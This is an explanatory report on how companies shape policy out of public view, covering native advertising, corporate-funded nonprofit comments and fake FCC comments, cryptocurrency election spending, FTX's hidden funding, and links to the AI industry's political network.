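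In 2018 The New York Times published "The Future of Energy", an online article about ExxonMobil's plan to make fuel from algae. The newspaper's T Brand Studio produced it as part of a campaign for which ExxonMobil paid $5 million, according to Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*. The article said the company would be able to make 10,000 barrels of algae fuel a day by 2025, but did not mention that this would equal only 0.2% of its refinery capacity. Massachusetts used the advertisement as an exhibit when it sued ExxonMobil for deceptive advertising in 2019. The company announced in 2023 that it was giving up on algae. ExxonKnews' *News outlets can't run 'native' Exxon ads without misleading the public* (2025) pointed out that the article was still on the Times website in March 2025.

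The climate news outlets Drilled and DeSmog examined hundreds of contracts, advertisements and marketing documents from October 2020 to October 2023. Drilled's *Readers for Sale* reports that ExxonMobil sponsored more than 300 editions of Washington Post newsletters in 2022. That year the Times studio made a podcast for BP, and in 2023 the Reuters studio made one for Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. Aramco executives appeared in all eight episodes. Publishers also sold video and events. AI companies have since sponsored policy media in similar ways. Michelle Amazeen, a Boston University researcher who studies this kind of advertising, wrote in *Previewing Native Ad Watch* (2026) that the Times reportedly earned more than $20 million from fossil fuel advertisers over those three years. She wrote the article for CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation.

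The Washington Post told The Nation that it labels all sponsored content clearly, names the advertiser and keeps its newsroom out of the work. But its studio told advertisers that it applied the paper's "award-winning investigative lens" to their stories. Mobil had bought space beside the journalism, while the studio was also offering advertisers some of the newsroom's reputation. The Post's defence depends on readers noticing and understanding the label.

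### Whether readers notice the label

Most readers in experiments did not recognise sponsored articles as advertising. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports an experiment in which 800 American adults saw a web page with an article about mobile banking. For most participants, the article was labelled as sponsored content for Bank of America. The rest saw the same article as ordinary news with a separate advertisement. Only 9% of those who saw the sponsored version recognised the article as advertising.

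Few readers recognised the advertisement under any label, but the label's wording and design made a difference. When the label said "partner content", 3.4% recognised it, compared with 9.8% for "sponsored content" and 12% for an explicit statement that it was a paid advertisement from the sponsor. Making the label larger and putting it on a red background doubled recognition from 5.5% to 11%.

The true rate may be somewhat higher. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked people whether they had seen any advertising on the page, and then where. Someone who knew the bank had paid for the article might still have answered no if they took "advertising" to mean a banner. But earlier experiments also produced low rates. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* described research in which fewer than one in five readers identified sponsored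 articles.

Publishers have a reason not to make labels clearer. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, people who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Existing differences between the two groups could partly explain this gap, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who recognised the advertisement. They also cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers noticed them too easily.

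### Whether labels and warnings protect readers

People can recognise an advertisement and still believe it. In 2025 Amazeen and colleagues at Boston University and Cambridge published an experiment that used "The Future of Energy" with 1,045 American adults. Most saw the advertisement in a simulated social media feed, while a control group saw no advertisement. Some of those shown the advertisement saw it with the line "Paid Post by ExxonMobil". Others first read a warning about energy companies' use of such advertisements, written as a post by the UN secretary-general. The rest saw both messages or neither.

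The label more than doubled the chance that people recognised the advertisement. But Gold, writing for Boston University, reported that people who saw the label were just as likely as those who didn't to agree that companies like ExxonMobil were "investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly". The warning did reduce agreement with the advertisement's claims. The control group agreed least, which is good evidence that a single exposure changed what people said they believed.

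It is less clear how much of that change was deception. ExxonMobil had worked on algae fuel, and Boston University attributed the control group's disagreement to not knowing about the project. People who read the advertisement learned something true but also got a misleading impression of the project's scale. Asking what share of ExxonMobil's business algae represented would have separated the two better. The warning's effect is similarly unclear, because people told to distrust energy companies' articles may have become sceptical of accurate claims too.

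Other research gives less reason to rely on warnings. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti (2023) tested messages meant to prepare people for climate disinformation and found almost no evidence that they protected anyone. Participants read climate disinformation rather than one company's sponsored article, so a specific warning just before a specific advertisement may still work better than general preparation. According to Gold, labels also disappear more often than not when people share sponsored articles on social media.

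### Whether naming donors makes advertisements less persuasive

The label "Paid Post by ExxonMobil" names a company most people know, but political groups can choose names that reveal much less. *Reading the Fine Print*, a study of disclosure in issue advertising, gives "Californians Against Higher Taxes" as an example of a name that suggests a grassroots movement, and argues that groups choose such names to add credibility. In experiments on state disclosure laws, Lesenyie found that in most cases ads that gave only the group's name worked no differently from ads with no disclosure.

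Naming the group's donors seems to have a larger effect. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed participants an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied what they learned about its funding. Those who saw information about the donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) also found that disclosing donors weakened a group's attack advertisement, making it no more effective than one from the opposing candidate, whether the group depended on small donors or large ones.

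A later experiment put the information in the advertisement itself, where viewers would normally see it. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,020 people online and showed them a professionally made ad attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. Some viewers saw only the name of the sponsor, an invented group called USA Forward, at the end. Some saw the group's top donors and the amounts they gave, and some saw a statement that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". Others saw the rival candidate named as the sponsor, or no disclaimer.

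Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version. It fell slightly less when viewers saw the top donors than when they saw no disclaimer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Significantly more people said they would vote for Erickson after seeing the donors' names than after reading that the group kept its donors secret, although neither version differed significantly from the one with no disclaimer. Telling viewers that the donors were secret did not make the attack less effective.

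These results suggest that hiding donors can give an advertiser a modest benefit. They come from attacks on unfamiliar or invented candidates, about whom participants had little other information. People may have held their opinions on climate rules for years, so the sponsor may matter more or less in a campaign over those rules. Disclosing a donor's name helps only if viewers know what that donor wants.

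### From readers to regulation

To see whether the campaign was working, Mobil's staff compared a decade of Times editorials with the company's arguments. They reported a "substantial change" in the newspaper's views toward Mobil's positions, but admitted in the same sentence that they could not prove a direct relationship because so many other factors affect editorial writers. The Nation treated the change as a victory for Schmertz's campaign, while Drilled called the effect debatable. Drilled's caution is justified, because the two oil crises of the 1970s gave editorial writers plenty of reasons to rethink energy policy whether or not they read Mobil's column. Comparing the Times with newspapers that did not carry the advertorials would have been a better test.

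Mobil also cited a survey in which readers of "Observations", another of its columns, held views closer to the company's than non-readers did. But people who already liked Mobil may have been more willing to read the column.

In the book *Content Confusion*, Amazeen argues that sponsored content can affect the substance of the journalism beside it as well as readers' opinions of that journalism. In the article for CAAD, Amazeen criticised the Times for quoting a professor on Spanish energy in March 2026 without saying that he directed a university chair linked to BP. Readers would have benefited from knowing this, but the omission is not evidence that advertising money influenced the report.

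Proposals in the mid-1970s to break up the large oil companies failed, and Mobil credited its government relations and public relations departments with leading the industry's fight against them. Of the claims made about the advertorials, this comes closest to showing a policy result. But Mobil was lobbying and advertising at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the advertorials from that of the lobbying, and the departments had an interest in taking the credit.

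The effect of the advertising also can't be judged from how much companies spent. Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, told The Nation that fossil fuel companies spend more on advertising, public relations and lobbying when politicians threaten their profits. Spending rose sharply before the Kyoto negotiations and fell once Republicans controlled the Senate. If companies spend most when regulation is most likely, a campaign that narrowly failed to stop a strict rule could look useless even if it had weakened the rule, and a year with no new regulation could suggest that advertising was unnecessary. The 1997 advertorials argued against ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States never ratified it, but Supran and Oreskes did not try to measure whether the advertorials had changed any senator's position.

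## US rulemaking: funded nonprofits and fabricated comments

While Mobil was buying newspaper space under its own name, its charitable foundation was funding other organisations that could help the company without using its name. The foundation's leaked budget recommendations for 1994 explained the "Benefits to Mobil" of most grants. One entry proposed $15,000 for the Academy of Natural Sciences, where a programme had the potential "to challenge the EPA behind-the-scenes" over regulation. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) cites the document and studies whether such gifts affect US regulation more generally.

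### How agencies use public comments

Congress often writes laws in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to fill in the details with binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft rule and gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. Anyone can comment, including companies, charities and private individuals. The agency must consider the comments, and it discusses their arguments when it publishes the final rule. It doesn't have to do what most commenters want, but companies and others can challenge the rule in court if they think the agency ignored their objections.

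Officials need these comments because outsiders often know things officials don't. A chemical company knows what a new filter would cost, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. If a conservation charity with no apparent stake in the company's profits gives a similar warning, officials have more reason to believe it. But the charity's warning isn't independent confirmation if the company funds the charity. Corporate foundations list their grants above $5,000 on public tax forms, but an official would have to search those forms for each commenter.

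When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana and the gay rights group GLAAD both wrote to the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in support of the merger. AT&T's foundation had given money to both, and neither told the FCC. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the funding became public.

### Matching gifts to comments

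Bertrand and colleagues began with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016. They collected the gifts of these companies' foundations from tax records and nearly a million comments by organisations from the government website regulations.gov, then matched the names. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 grantees (nonprofits that had received money from at least one of the foundations). Every company and grantee had commented on at least one rule since 2003.

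Companies and their grantees were more likely to comment on the same rule soon after a gift. Most companies and charities have little in common, so the average chance that a given pair would comment on the same rule in a given year was 0.175%. A gift in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76% increase, equivalent to a rise to about 0.31%. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a company's habit of funding like-minded charities cannot explain it. Also allowing for years in which a company or charity was unusually active reduced the estimated increase to 46%.

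They next compared the wording of the comments. They converted each comment into a vector, a list of numbers based on its words, with more weight on rare words. The similarity score for two comments is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. After a recent gift, a grantee's comment was closer to the company's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This change is small, and its standard error of 3.5 points means that the data are also compatible with no change. A less demanding comparison, which did not hold the pair constant, gave a smaller but more precise estimate of 4.7%.

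Similar words can also express opposite views, so Bertrand and colleagues scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that grantees systematically opposed their donors, but also no sign that a gift brought the tone of the donor's and grantee's comments closer together. Their evidence that gifts affect what nonprofits say is therefore weaker than their evidence that gifts affect which rules nonprofits comment on.

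Finally, the researchers compared companies' comments with the agency's published discussion of the rule. They didn't use the rule's binding text because it may change only a single word of existing regulation, which makes it hard to compare with a comment. The discussion was closer to a company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation if one of the company's recent grantees had also commented on the rule. At agencies that regularly name commenters, a company was more than twice as likely to be mentioned if a recent grantee had commented. The citation results were much weaker when the researchers included all agencies. Controlling for companies' spending on lobbying the agency made almost no difference.

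An agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules. Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and argued that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. Some of the extra attention that Bertrand and colleagues measured may therefore have been agencies explaining why they disagreed with a company.

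In other cases, regulators did change the binding text. Wells Fargo objected that the draft Volcker Rule, which limited speculative trading by banks, would require banks to check trades one by one, and regulators reworded part of the rule to address this. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received money from Wells Fargo, had also complained that the rule was too complex. But several other commenters had raised the same concern as Wells Fargo, so the council's comment may have made no difference.

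### An invented example

Suppose a chemical company, Northfield, makes a solvent that the EPA wants to limit in rivers. A river charity, Clearwater, has commented on many of the same EPA rules, and the similarity between their comments is usually 0.40. In 2012 Northfield's foundation gives Clearwater $50,000. When the EPA proposes the limit in 2013, Northfield comments that it would close factories and asks for a five-year delay. Clearwater supports the limit but also asks for a delay, to protect jobs in river towns. The similarity between these two comments is 0.46.

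The usual score of 0.40 reflects what the two organisations always have in common, such as an interest in rivers. Only the extra 0.06 counts as a change after the gift. Suppose that the EPA's discussion of the final rule scores 0.50 for similarity to Northfield's comment and 0.45 for similarity to Southgate's. Southgate is a rival that made much the same argument but funded nobody. The study's result on agencies is an average of many such differences, adjusted for how closely agencies usually follow each company.

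Clearwater may have asked for the delay because it wanted Northfield to renew the grant. Or it may have appointed a new director in 2011 who grew up in a factory town and worried about jobs, and Northfield could have noticed and decided to support the charity. The scores would be the same in both cases.

### Influence or prior agreement

Bertrand and colleagues call the first possibility "comments-for-sale" and the second "comments facilitation". Their design compares each pair with itself, so it controls well for companies choosing to fund charities they have long agreed with. In the strictest version of the analysis, gifts made in the year after a comment did not predict joint commenting, so the results are unlikely to come from general closeness between donor and grantee or from companies rewarding charities afterwards.

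The design cannot rule out that a charity and a company came to agree shortly before the gift. The researchers suggest that companies would need to target their donations very precisely for this to explain the results. That may not be difficult, since they also point out that large companies employ specialists who monitor agencies every day. A company that knows a rule is coming could look for charities that already share its view.

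Documents and testimony from individual cases give clearer evidence of whether funding influences nonprofits' comments. In 2014 the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sent state regulators comments that copied lobbying material from the power company Florida Power and Light word for word. The company had doubled its donations that year. The regulators cited the comments when they cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The organisation's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company. In Missouri, the coal company Peabody stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised coal in comments to the EPA.

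Those cases do not show how common such bargains are. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that companies gave $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the companies, equal to about 47% of what the companies spent lobbying the agencies. Much of that money probably had nothing to do with the rules. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of corporate foundations, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Hidden influence could exceed either estimate, because companies can also give directly rather than through a foundation, and those gifts are even harder to trace.

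### The net neutrality comments

AT&T's grantees were real organisations that had chosen to write to the FCC, but in 2017 the FCC received millions of comments in the names of people who had not written to it. It was proposing to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access to them. The proposal drew a record of more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

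More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal funded by Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Comcast and industry trade groups. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes an email in which a broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, said they wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

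According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), Broadband for America used six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, to find people who would agree to send a comment. Most sign-ups were to come from requests placed beside marketing offers, such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. The lead generators instead used real people's names without their consent. One comment opposing net neutrality carried the name of a man from Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

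Subcontracting put several companies between the industry and the forgeries. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers had stolen and posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign.

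James found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but she found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. In 2021, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The first three had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments to the FCC, the EPA and the agency that oversees offshore energy.

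The industry's lack of direct knowledge is a defence against the charge of fraud but not of astroturfing. The organisers hid the industry's involvement, so the comments would have misled the FCC about who was behind them even if every person named had agreed to take part.

Slightly more fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it. A 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not identify who had sent another 1.6 million. HuffPost reported that these comments used names and addresses invented by software, so they did not impersonate real people as the industry's campaign had. Fake comments are poor evidence of corporate money, since one student produced nearly as many as a $4.2 million campaign. Investigators could link the other 8.5 million to the broadband industry because they obtained its internal documents.

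The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before they arrived, and the two sides had similar numbers of fakes. In the final order, quoted by Decker in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*, the commission said it "did not rely" on the suspect comments. The FCC also wrote that its order cited no comments that simply stated support or opposition under multiple names. It had an interest in saying so, but its account fits earlier research, cited by Tran and colleagues, which found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

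Genuine comments do not seem to have decided the repeal either. Fortune (2017) reported an estimate by the data scientist Jeff Kao that more than 99% of the unique comments written by people favored keeping the rules. People who write their own comments do not necessarily represent the public, but the FCC clearly did not follow the majority of them. The fake comments may have made the repeal easier to defend in public, but James's findings establish only that the industry intended this.

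### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

Companies can also influence regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can check. Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, looked for signs of this in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish draft rules and requests for information, and selected 40 AI-related proposals and requests that had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, and 2,664 remained after they removed duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages.

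The researchers used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did, and civil society groups cited them at more than three times the business rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

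The researchers had expected businesses to rely more on their own work than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. About 56% of the commenters they examined cited themselves at least once. Of all self-citations, 55% came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), compared with 39% for universities.

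Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that companies are using public comments alone to overwhelm AI regulators with information, which is a reasonable reading of the citation counts. They also described civil society groups as "honest brokers", experts who widen policymakers' options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data support this less well, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured, and a group can cite 50 sources that all support the same policy. Citation counts also don't capture arguments that need few sources, such as the warnings about China in OpenAI's comment on the US AI Action Plan.

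The study could not measure whether any of the evidence influenced regulators, because many of the proposals and requests have not produced a regulation. It also classified commenters by type of organisation without examining who funded them, so a university centre funded by an AI company would count as a university, and an AI safety group funded by a wealthy donor would count as civil society. Matching commenters to grant records, as Bertrand and colleagues did, could identify some of these ties but would miss money that did not pass through a corporate foundation.

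## Cryptocurrency: election spending and secret media funding

Cryptocurrency companies gave well over $100 million to a super PAC called Fairshake in the 2024 elections and reported the gifts under their own names, whereas the organisers of the broadband industry's comment campaign hid its funders. But Fairshake's advertisements almost never mentioned cryptocurrency, so most viewers could not tell why anyone had paid for them. Some of Fairshake's donors and strategists later helped set up the AI industry's political network.

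### Who paid for Fairshake

Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023. The cryptocurrency industry wanted Congress to pass laws that would let it operate without surprise lawsuits from federal regulators, who were highly sceptical of it under President Biden. *Fairshake*, a FactCheck.org profile, describes two affiliated super PACs: Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats.

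Three sources supplied about 83% of the $162.5 million that Fairshake raised for 2024, according to the election filings compiled in Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its executives gave $46.5 million. Ripple, a payments company, gave $45 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $44 million. Their interests overlapped with Coinbase's, since their firm had invested in the exchange and The Information lists Andreessen as a member of its board.

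Those gifts were publicly disclosed, but the industry also had a channel that the public could not inspect. The Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto is a spokesman for both Fairshake and the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a dark-money group founded in early 2023. White, in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms*, cites a CNBC report that Coinbase backs the foundation, and infers that its other donors probably overlap with Fairshake's. That is plausible, but no public filing can confirm it.

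### Advertisements that left out cryptocurrency

*No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (Axios, 2024) reviewed 59 advertisements that the three super PACs ran between September 1 and October 24, 2024. None mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the technology behind it. They dealt with inflation, immigration, health care and other subjects that voters already cared about. One, for a South Carolina congressman, warned that China was trying to establish a new world order.

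A viewer in Ohio would have seen the name Defend American Jobs, which reveals as little as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". To learn that cryptocurrency companies were behind it, the viewer would have had to search the FEC's records. The advocacy was partly disclosed, since those records named the donors, but the advertisements left out the donors' reason for paying. Matthew Erickson, a political consultant, told Axios that this was normal because an industry that spends on elections wants its allies to win and doesn't need to persuade voters about its own legislation. He also admitted that the practice makes it "very challenging to figure out whose interests are being pushed".

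Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who ran in California's Senate primary in March 2024. It spent about $10 million on advertisements that called her a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, according to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*. Porter had once questioned the industry's effect on the power grid but had taken no real position on cryptocurrency. Fairshake reportedly expected her to side with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of the industry.

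Fairshake explained its motive to the voters most likely to agree with its donors, while other voters heard about Porter's character. A few days before the primary, it aimed online advertisements at Californians who owned cryptocurrency, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that it wanted them to "know about her hostility toward the technology".

Porter finished a distant third, and Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". The top two candidates advanced to the general election, and Porter was close enough to second place in a poll shortly before the vote that the advertisements could have mattered. But her rivals also had other help, including $5 million that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel group, gave to a super PAC supporting Adam Schiff, who won.

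The network spent most in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had criticized cryptocurrency, and his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, was a blockchain entrepreneur. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million to help Moreno, on advertisements about subjects such as Social Security and Moreno's life story. Moreno won, and Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the committee, later told an industry conference that cryptocurrency companies had "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". Scott had reason to flatter that audience, and Trump carried Ohio on the same day, so Moreno might have won with much less help.

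Fairshake's record of backing winners may also be partly due to its choice of races. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that AIPAC, its staff or its super PAC had also spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake's network entered. Two people with knowledge of Fairshake's internal discussions said that it often followed AIPAC's lead, partly because that made victory more likely. Fairshake denied this. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates in a year when about 470 seats in Congress were up for election, so most races would have overlapped anyway. Even if Fairshake followed AIPAC into races it was likely to win, those wins could still make politicians fear it. One cryptocurrency advocate told Mueller that the spending was meant to create a "mystique", so that politicians would never dare to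 oppose the industry.

### The GENIUS Act

The industry's first major law, the GENIUS Act of 2025, followed within nine months of the election. It regulates stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of another asset, here the US dollar. Roll Call's *Senate passes stablecoin bill* (2025) explains that issuers must hold safe reserves they can sell quickly, such as US government debt, and must answer to a federal or state supervisor. Such a law restricts the industry but also gives it official approval.

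The GENIUS Act nearly failed on May 8, 2025, when every Senate Democrat refused to let it go forward, leaving it short of the 60 votes it needed. They included Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, each of whom Protect Progress had helped with about $10 million the year before. Democrats told Axios that they wanted changes and had not had time to read the new text (*Everyone's claiming victory after Senate's crypto meltdown*, 2025). Trump's own interests had also hardened their opposition. His family's cryptocurrency business had just launched a stablecoin (White, *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*), so he stood to profit from the market that the bill would regulate.

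On June 17 the Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30. Eighteen Democrats supported it and two Republicans opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help* (2025). In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it, and Trump signed it on July 18. A second bill, the CLARITY Act, which would set how the government regulates other digital assets, passed the House with 78 Democratic votes but stalled in the Senate.

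### Whether fear of Fairshake moved votes

Fairshake's supporters made the threat fairly explicit. Before the 2025 votes, it had more than $100 million ready for the next elections. Vlasto, speaking for the Cedar Innovation Foundation, said the legislation would be "the most important vote members will take this Congress". Stand With Crypto, a Coinbase-backed advocacy group, planned to grade politicians mainly by their votes on the two bills, and the industry used such grades to decide whom to support.

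Politicians clearly thought about this money. When the GENIUS Act stalled in May, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee immediately warned that anyone backing Democrats "in hopes of crypto progress is ignoring reality". A year later, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), Republicans were angry that Fairshake, which had $165 million to spend, had not said whether it would oppose Brown's new Senate run.

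Some candidates also changed their positions. Brown adopted a more neutral tone for his 2026 campaign, though other pro-cryptocurrency groups still spent $8 million against him, as the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* reported. Losing to a $40 million campaign is an obvious explanation. The reasons are less clear for Mike Rogers, a Republican who ran against Slotkin in Michigan. In 2017 he said that bitcoin was "98% used for illicit activity", but by 2024 he supported the industry. White suggests that he was hoping for its money, but Trump also went from sceptic to supporter, so Rogers may have followed his party.

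The change of president is enough to explain how Republicans in Congress voted. Trump supported the GENIUS Act, and his party would almost certainly have backed it without Fairshake. Crypto super PACs spent about $2 million on the special elections of two Florida Republicans, and White describes their votes for the industry's bills as an immediate return on that money, but any other Republican in those seats would probably have voted the same way. The GENIUS Act did not depend on Moreno's victory over Brown either. It passed with votes to spare, and even if Brown had kept his seat, Republicans would have taken control of the Senate and he would have lost his chairmanship.

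The Democratic votes are harder to explain, and the bill needed some of them to pass the Senate. In 2024 most House Democrats followed the Biden administration in rejecting the industry's bills. Once Biden and his regulators left office, Democrats could vote for such a bill without defying their own president. But they also had new reasons to oppose it, because it gave Trump a victory and his family might profit. Biden's departure therefore does not fully explain why so many voted yes.

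In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what separated the House Democrats who voted for the two bills from those who did not. Money from cryptocurrency interests was one factor. For every extra $1,000 a member received, the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act rose by 0.2%, so a member with an even chance of voting yes would have about a 55% chance after receiving another $100,000. Democrats who were more conservative or represented richer districts were also more likely to vote yes. So were those with more Hispanic constituents, perhaps because supporters argued that cryptocurrency would make it cheaper to send money to relatives abroad. Ferguson and colleagues openly oppose the industry's agenda, and the paper discloses that Ferguson advises Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

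Donors may have given to members who already agreed with them. In an earlier study of banking rules, the same researchers reduced this problem by following Democrats who had voted for the rules and later voted to weaken them under the same president. The cryptocurrency votes, by contrast, came just after a new president took office.

The study is also a poor test of whether members voted out of fear of industry spending against them. A member who voted yes to avoid a $10 million attack might have received nothing from the industry, and so would appear uninfluenced by money. The researchers found that a member's margin of victory made no difference to how they voted, which is some evidence against fear, since members in close races have the most to lose. But Fairshake had also attacked Democrats in primaries, where a safe seat offers no protection.

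Later events suggest that fear of Fairshake's spending had a limited effect on Democrats. When the Senate Banking Committee approved the CLARITY Act in May 2026, nine of its eleven Democrats voted against it, even though Fairshake had more money in hand than it had spent in all of 2024. The change of administration best explains why the GENIUS Act could become law. Fairshake may have won the bill some additional Democratic votes, but nobody has shown how many.

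### FTX's hidden loans and donations

Before Fairshake, the best-known political spender in cryptocurrency was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. He concealed much more than Fairshake later did. On December 9, 2022, Axios revealed that he had been secretly funding The Block, a cryptocurrency news and research company (Reuters, *FTX secretly funded crypto news site*, 2022).

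Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, made three loans to The Block's chief executive, Michael McCaffrey. He used $12 million in 2021 to buy out the company's other investors and $15 million in early 2022 to help pay its running costs. He spent another $16 million on property in the Bahamas. In his resignation statement, reprinted in Flashes & Flames' *McCaffrey quits The Block in SBF crisis* (2022), he said the company had been in "a precarious place" when he first needed money.

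McCaffrey's successor, Bobby Moran, said in The Block's own report that nobody else there had known about the loans, and that he had seen no evidence of McCaffrey trying to influence coverage of FTX. If nobody else knew, reporters could not have been deliberately protecting the lender. But Moran was trying to save the company, so an independent comparison with other outlets' coverage would be better evidence. The loans mattered even if they changed no article, because neither readers nor reporters could take into account that the chief executive owed the outlet's survival to one of the people it covered.

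Bankman-Fried also hid political donations. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) reports that prosecutors accused him of steering tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to influence cryptocurrency regulation. The money was given in other people's names, so the public record listed the wrong donors. Prosecutors dropped this charge because the Bahamas had not extradited him on it, so no jury ruled on it. However, two of his executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to taking part in such a scheme. Ferguson and colleagues argue that news reports wrongly portrayed FTX as giving overwhelmingly to Democrats because they used incomplete figures.

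Bankman-Fried openly supported AI safety. In 2022 his philanthropic fund, the FTX Future Fund, announced grants for work on the dangers of advanced AI. FTX's money also bought a stake of about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Recipients knew who was paying them, but not that Bankman-Fried was taking money from FTX's customers. A jury convicted him of fraud for this in 2023.

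Cryptocurrency fortunes have funded more than one side of the AI debate. Bankman-Fried funded people worried about AI, while Andreessen and Horowitz later funded campaigns against candidates who wanted to regulate it.

### From Fairshake to the AI industry's network

The most important personal link is Chris Lehane, a Democratic strategist who worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes him as the person who set up Fairshake. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, said that cryptocurrency had been "on the brink of extinction" in the United States until he "helped us flip DC on its head". Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and was running its global policy work by August. Blockworks' *Crypto Hiring* reported that he also joined Coinbase's board that summer. During the 2024 campaign he was therefore both an OpenAI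 executive and a director of Coinbase, Fairshake's largest donor.

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. OpenAI agrees that the organisers consulted Lehane but says he has no current involvement. Lapowsky cites a report that he still gives informal advice.

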